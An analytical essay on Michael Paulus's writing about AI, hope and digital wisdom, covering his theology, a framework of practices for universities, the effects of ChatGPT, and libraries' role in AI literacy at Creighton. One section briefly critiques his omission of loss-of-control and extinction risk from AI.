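Paulus often combines a message for believers with one for everyone else. In the AI and Faith interview he talks about both making the world a better place and new creation. In the business essay he gives general reasons for hope, then adds reasons for Christians. He leaves out new creation when he talks to librarians. He told Hays in March 2026 that he wanted readers to have hope for themselves, their societies, their species, their world and the library. But he still listed the apocalyptic imagination among the new book's important ideas, and one of its chapters has that title. His theology seems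 to stay the same while he varies how much of it he mentions. A secular reader may therefore not realize how much his confidence depends on a belief about God that she doesn't share.

### The danger he leaves out

In the Weter Lecture, Paulus discusses the possibility of human extinction by drawing on Melanie Mitchell, an AI scientist who published a general guide to the field in 2019. Stephen Hawking had warned that full AI could end the human race, Musk had called it the biggest existential threat, and Gates couldn't understand why some people weren't concerned. These concerns surprised Mitchell, because AI seemed to her "nowhere close" to broad human intelligence. Paulus remarks that most robots are mostly harmless and tells the joke about his vacuum cleaner and his dog, but he adds no argument of his own.

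Paulus's joke about his dog and a vacuum cleaner deserves to be taken more seriously. In it, a machine with a goal works out that a living creature is in its way and decides to remove it, which is roughly what people fear about losing control of AI. Paulus answers that his dog would win against a vacuum cleaner "with its current technology stack," but that answer only holds while the machine is weak.

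In the 2024 essay, Paulus asks readers to avoid two extremes, "AI will save us!" and "AI will destroy us!" He then lists the ethical problems that need work: biased data, surveillance, systems that nobody can explain, exploitation, the capture of people's attention and the "outsourcing of human agency." The list omits loss of control, where a system acts against people's wishes. Outsourcing comes closest, but there people give their decisions away. Calling the belief that AI will destroy us an extreme also makes it sound like a mood to avoid, when the question is how likely destruction is.

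Other religious writers do discuss extinction and loss of control, sometimes on the same websites. Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025) names human extinction through superintelligence as one of two dangers people are warning about. An article on the AI and Faith site considers what would happen if a country built a superintelligence and lost control of it.

### How he could reply

Paulus's best reply would start from the lecture, where he quotes Karel Čapek's complaint that modern industry had "escaped from the control of human hands" but couldn't stop because so many lives depended on it. He reads Babel as a warning against self-serving autonomy, and he accepts much of Ellul's account of systems that pursue their own goals. He could say that people began losing control to companies and economies long before AI, and that dangerous AI is what to expect from an industry that can't slow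 down. Loss of control would then be part of his case against Babylon, and the remedy would begin with the companies.

This would explain why people build systems they can't control, which a purely technical account may leave out. It would be less help once such a system existed, because Paulus's remedy for oppressive structures is regular human intervention, which works only if people can still stop the system.

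He could also separate hope from optimism. As he points out in the documentary post, oppressed people wrote the apocalypses, and their hope didn't depend on good odds. Nearly everyone in *Seveneves* dies before the new beginning. So Paulus could accept that a catastrophe is likely and remain hopeful, though he would have to stop treating the expectation of disaster as an extreme. He would also need to explain why people should work to prevent a catastrophe if they can remain hopeful through it. His concern for justice could give him a reason, since the people who die in a catastrophe don't benefit from what comes after it.

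Paulus's March 2026 interview doesn't address this question. When Hays asked whether he wanted to add anything, he brought up the future of work, which is the subject of his next book. *Creighton libraries lead AI literacy*, an April 2026 article in The Creightonian, mentions a campus lecture he gave called "The Place of AI in a Hope-Filled Future."

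## What does he think universities and libraries should do about AI?

Paulus thinks universities should teach students to judge digital technology by what matters most to them, and give them regular practice in paying attention and thinking for themselves. He wants libraries to take a leading role. Universities are better placed than churches to carry out the proactive design he recommends, because they choose which software to buy, write the rules for using it and decide what students must learn. But he and his colleagues developed most of this advice before chatbots could write a passable essay.

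### Where "digital wisdom" came from

Paulus took the term from Marc Prensky, an education consultant who had popularized the phrase "digital natives" and later decided that familiarity with technology wasn't enough. Prensky wanted people to use digital technologies wisely and become wiser by doing so. In a June 2015 piece on the idea, Paulus and Ryan Ingersoll pointed out that incoming college students were losing confidence in their computer skills and reported only modest improvement by graduation.

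Paulus then wrote the longer *Christian Scholar's Review* essay with Bruce Baker and Mike Langford. The journal didn't publish it until 2019, but Paulus says in *Digital Transformation*, a Patheos post, that their blog grew out of the essay.

In his March 2018 post on Patheos, Paulus describes three digital divides: in access to devices and networks, in literacy (how well people can use the technology and judge what they find with it), and in wisdom. His example is Facebook, which had just lost control of the personal data of some 50 million users. In one poll, only 41% of American adults trusted the company to obey privacy laws. A digitally literate person can read Facebook's terms and change the privacy settings, but a digitally wise person, he writes, would ask "more probing questions" about such a powerful company.

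Paulus doesn't list the questions, but he says that people need a story about where they have been, where they want to go and how to get there, and that people without one will be governed by other people's stories. This makes wisdom much harder to assess than access or literacy, because a person can have a strong story about the future and still make foolish decisions about Facebook.

In *9.5 Theses about Technology*, Paulus (2019) lists the assumptions that underlie this advice and that he had been using in his courses. He holds that technology has helped make people human from the beginning, that no technology is inevitable or neutral, and that managing attention is the greatest challenge people now face. He also thinks that people see only the surface of their devices and miss the systems and surveillance underneath. The half-thesis is that innovation needs to be balanced with looking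 after what already exists, and that human creation should have limits. He counts it as a half because he isn't sure where those limits should be. This leaves a large gap in his advice about AI, because a university deciding whether to adopt a system needs to know when to reject one.

### The 2019 framework

In *A Framework for Digital Wisdom in Higher Education*, Paulus, Baker and Langford borrow a comparison from the historian Chad Wellmon. Critics of German intellectual life once complained of a "plague of books" that produced useless writing and distracted readers. Reformers responded by building the modern research university, where students learned disciplined ways of working with knowledge. Paulus and his colleagues think universities need to do something similar now. They say universities are hastily updating their equipment and neglecting the practices that teach people to use it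 well.

They write for Christian universities, and their framework has three parts. The first is a shared goal, which for them is the Christian hope of new creation. The second is "cultural exegesis," which means studying a technology as a scholar studies a text, to find the beliefs built into it. They organize this study around three questions from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, about what people can know, what they may hope and what they should do. The third is "counter-formation," which relies on James K. A. Smith's argument that everyday habits train people's desires much as worship does. If using a phone all day is one such habit, students need other habits to counter it.

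The table shows how the questions lead to practices.

| Kant's question | What is at stake | Virtue | Practices | What students might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can we know? | Attention | Faith | Meditation and fasting | Do one task at a time, take notes on paper, turn off notifications while studying |
| What may we hope? | Identity | Hope | Sabbath and worship | Stop work for a few moments in class, treat study as part of worship |
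| What should we do? | Agency | Love | Solitude and silence | Spend time alone when considering a vocation, keep silence and write a short reflection on it |

Fasting here means giving up something good for a while so that you can return to it with clearer priorities. Paulus and colleagues therefore don't want to ban devices from classrooms. They agree with the education writer Cathy Davidson that students learn to use devices better through careful practice. They also disagree with the Christian author Andy Crouch, who thinks digital technology does almost nothing to form human beings.

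The practices are inexpensive and more specific than most university statements about technology, but Paulus and colleagues offer no evidence that the practices work. A university could easily test them, for example by assigning a weekly hour of silence in half the sections of a course and comparing how students in the two groups study.

The framework also relies on people sharing a goal. The reason for keeping a Sabbath is to rehearse the life God intends for people, and a student who doesn't believe that can still turn off notifications, but only as a rest break. Paulus sets out a simpler version in *Elements of Digital Wisdom*, also on Patheos, which a secular university could adopt unchanged. It consists of attention, analysis and agency.

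### What changed with ChatGPT

Wicks and Paulus (2022), in *21st Century Learning Skills and Artificial Intelligence*, recommend teaching the "4Cs" of creativity, critical thinking, communication and collaboration, a list promoted by a coalition of educators, policymakers and businesses. Their chapter came out in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. They think AI is good for education when it gives students more control over their learning, and less so when teachers use it mainly to monitor students or automate grading. They mention exam-monitoring software that failed to recognize students of color, who then couldn't take their exams.

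Wicks and Paulus cite a 2019 dissertation by Katherine Landon to show that schools neglect these skills. Of the students Landon surveyed, 89% thought creativity was important to teach, but only 39% had been taught it or had practiced it in class. For communication, the figures were 94% and 54%. The survey is decent evidence that students want the skills. It doesn't show that the skills will protect anyone's job, though Wicks and Paulus suggest that students who have them and a liberal arts education may "future-proof their professional lives against AI."

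Some of the chapter is still relevant. Wicks and Paulus imagine students brainstorming with an AI system and concentrating on analyzing and refining its ideas, as many teachers now ask them to do. They also worry that an AI trained on narrow data could limit the range of ideas students come up with.

Other parts have dated, such as the claim that people have a "distinct advantage" in abductive reasoning, which means choosing the most likely explanation when the evidence is incomplete. The example is a teacher who guesses that a student's work is late for personal reasons and allows more time. A current chatbot will readily make that guess if someone describes the situation to it. The suggestion that working with AI could eliminate social loafing, where one member of a group leaves the work to the others, has also dated, because a student can now leave all the work to a chatbot.

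A year later, the worry had shifted from how universities might use AI on students to how students might use it themselves. On June 2, 2023, Robertson, Paulus and colleagues (2023) presented *From DX to AI*, a ten-minute session at a workshop for educational technologists in British Columbia. The five presenters included librarians, a writing professor and specialists in course design. They described workshops on AI writing tools and grants for work on writing and AI. They also described a plan to combine help with research, reading and writing in one studio, and a possible move from information literacy to digital literacy in the general curriculum.

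The presenters also raised questions they hadn't settled. One was whether a university where many professors worry about AI writing should switch off the AI detector from the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin, or leave it on and teach professors about its problems. Another was how much time professors can spare for AI when the university also has to worry about equity and enrollment. The presenters wanted to talk more about teaching and relationships and less about catching cheats.

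"Digital wisdom" had become a looser term by then. Robertson and colleagues used it for efforts that had begun separately, and they mentioned none of the six spiritual practices in their description of the session. The looser meaning probably made the idea easier to use across a campus, but it also removed most of what distinguished it from ordinary good teaching.

### An illustration: a student, a chatbot and an essay

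The following case is invented to show how the 2019 framework might apply to a chatbot. It isn't an example from Paulus or his colleagues.

A first-year student has a week to write a history essay on why the Irish potato famine killed so many people, and she is thinking of asking a chatbot for a draft. She would start with the goal of the assignment. Her teacher presumably wants her to learn how to weigh causes and defend a judgment, not just to produce 1,500 words about the famine. A chatbot could supply the words, but she won't learn those skills by handing in its draft.

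She can then use Kant's questions to examine what the chatbot offers. Could she defend each claim in the draft without the chatbot? Does using it this way help her become the person she hopes to be? Did she choose her argument herself, and will she tell her teacher how she used the chatbot?

Following the practices, she fasts from the chatbot for two days, reads her sources with her phone off, and writes a rough argument on paper. She then asks the chatbot for the best objections to her argument, checks them against sources in the library's databases, and decides which to accept. She attaches a note on what the chatbot contributed.

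This would probably lead to a better essay and a better-educated student, if she wants to learn. A student with three deadlines and a job can skip the fast, and nobody will know. The framework includes no guidance on how the teacher could find out or what grade to give. The teacher could talk to each student about the essay for five minutes, which would fit the emphasis on relationships, but with 60 students that takes five hours.

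### Why Paulus puts his hope in libraries

In 2019, Paulus and colleagues argued that a library is better than the internet for getting information because librarians help people understand what they find. They compared this with the story in the Book of Acts of an Ethiopian official who needs someone to explain the scripture he is reading. Paulus developed the argument in two papers for librarians in 2021. In *The Augmented Library*, he points out that libraries began automating their work more than fifty years ago, so they have long experience of the changes other institutions now face. In *Postdigital Librarianship*, he claims that librarians are "well positioned" to help shape better futures.

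In *Revisiting the Meaning of the City and the Library*, a paper for a Berkeley conference on AI and virtue, Paulus (2023) then brought libraries into his disagreement with Jacques Ellul. He argued that the library, like Ellul's self-running city, is an artificial system, but one that adds to human intelligence, partly because it comes with practices that form the people who use it.

This is a better reply to Ellul than the verse about treasures entering New Jerusalem, because libraries exist and anyone can examine what they have done. But it is weaker when applied to AI, because a library doesn't pursue goals, and its good record may show only that passive tools are fairly safe. An AI agent that carries out a long task by itself is more like Ellul's city than like a library.

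### *Hope in the Library*

Paulus's 2026 book has 36 essays, most of them three or four pages long. According to its table of contents, libraries have three roles. As an archive, a library preserves what people remember and understand. As a "site of anticipation," it helps them imagine the future, and as a "place of action," it trains their attention and their ability to act. The book covers these roles in order, through the library of the past, the libraries of imagined futures and the library of the present.

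The scheme is close to the one he used in 2018, when he wrote that people could get past the digital divide with a story made up of memories, intended futures and actions. His example then was a Christian story. In *Hope in the Library*, an institution open to everyone fills the role that the Christian story had, so this is the version of his argument that secular readers can most easily accept.

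When people predict the end of libraries, Paulus points to history. He told Hays that libraries got through earlier upheavals by developing new human practices to accompany new technological processes. His framework of information, automation and virtue builds on this. When a library automates part of how it handles information, it should also design a practice that helps people use the new process reflectively and responsibly. If it buys a tool that summarizes research papers, for instance, it should also teach students to check the summaries against the papers. The abstract of *Hope in the Library* calls libraries "an essential counterbalance to impersonal and automated systems."

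The historical argument helps against people who said that the internet would make libraries obsolete, but chatbots are a harder case. In 2019, Paulus and colleagues preferred libraries to the internet because libraries had people who could explain things. A chatbot also explains things, at any hour, and a shy student may find it easier to approach than a reference desk. Paulus could still argue that a librarian answers to the university for mistakes and wants the student to learn. Those are good reasons to keep librarians, but students may still not consult them.

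Paulus's essay "Library 2041" appears among others on imagined libraries of the future. Its title looks like a response to *AI 2041*, a book he had criticized in his 2022 lecture for having no libraries in it. The essay may describe what that book left out, but the title alone doesn't establish this, and about four pages leave little room for a detailed reply.

### Librarians and the future of work

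In a March 2026 interview with Hays, Paulus said libraries can prepare people to work with AI by providing career resources, helping them work out their vocation, teaching AI literacy across disciplines, and introducing the ethical questions that different professions share. He called this a "double challenge" because librarians also have to prepare themselves. He thinks their experience of managing change gives them a lot to offer other professions. His next book, *A PARADIGM for the Future of Work*, is meant to provide a framework for creating meaningful work with AI.

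Ian Hughes, a humanities librarian at Creighton, takes a similar view. He told The Creightonian that people in the late 1990s said the internet would take away jobs, but "it just changed the way we did our jobs."

However, librarians' experience is a poor guide to how technological change affects other workers, because their profession survived. Typesetters also had long experience of technological change, and their trade mostly disappeared. The 2022 chapter with Wicks mentions a prediction by Kai-Fu Lee that AI and robots would take over 40% of jobs within fifteen years. If anything like that happens, many people will need income and new jobs more than AI literacy, and libraries can help them look for work but can't create it.

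### Are librarians well placed to lead?

Librarians have relevant skills. At Creighton, they teach students to ask where an AI answer came from, whose perspective is missing and whether the sources exist. They also explain how general chatbots differ from research tools such as Scopus AI and Keenious, which draw on scholarly databases and are less likely to make things up. Yvonne Dooley, who runs research and instruction there, calls this a natural extension of what libraries already taught. In Paulus's scheme, most of this teaching counts as literacy and some as ethics.

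Their record of leading is less impressive. *Transcending Binaries of Agency through Librarians' Discursive Constructions of AI* (2025), a study of how librarians talk about AI, finds that they clearly want to take charge of their field's future, but notes that others may see them as reacting to new technologies. Creighton's libraries fit that description. A librarian there recalls in *Information Today* that their interest in AI officially began after ChatGPT came out. The staff then rushed to workshops, searched for articles that chatbots had made up, and used a checklist from Elon University. Paulus had been writing about AI for almost five years by then, but he was at Seattle Pacific.

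Creighton has moved quickly since. The State Library of North Carolina's event listing, *AI in Higher Education*, credits Creighton's modest size, shared mission and supportive provost. A large public university may have none of these advantages. The listing also presents university libraries as natural "conveners" of campus discussions about AI.

Mertes (2024), in *Google.org invests in AI learning at Creighton*, reports that Creighton's libraries also received $250,000 from Google's philanthropic arm for their emerging technologies initiative, which Paulus leads. The money supports pilot projects across the campus, and the initiative also includes virtual reality and a workshop for making things. Paulus said students would learn about ethics and public policy as well as practical uses. Google's regional head of public policy talked about new careers and Nebraska's economy. Nothing suggests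 that Google has influenced what the librarians teach. Still, Paulus once said that a wise person asks probing questions about powerful technology companies, and librarians may find that harder when one of those companies funds their program.

In 2026 Creighton University chose Paulus as the first executive director of its Institute for Adaptive Intelligence, which was due to open that fall. The institute is supposed to support courses, staff training, research and public partnerships across the university. His appointment is good evidence that a university will let a librarian lead on AI, but Paulus may be an exception, since few librarians have written or edited three books on the subject.

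Librarians elsewhere are more likely to recognize Dooley's problem. Creighton's libraries have AI learning outcomes, research tools and a technology lab, and they are studying first-year students' opinions with a university in England. But they have no guaranteed time with students because the curriculum is already crowded. Dooley told The Creightonian that the biggest challenge is "trying to get faculty to let us in those classrooms."
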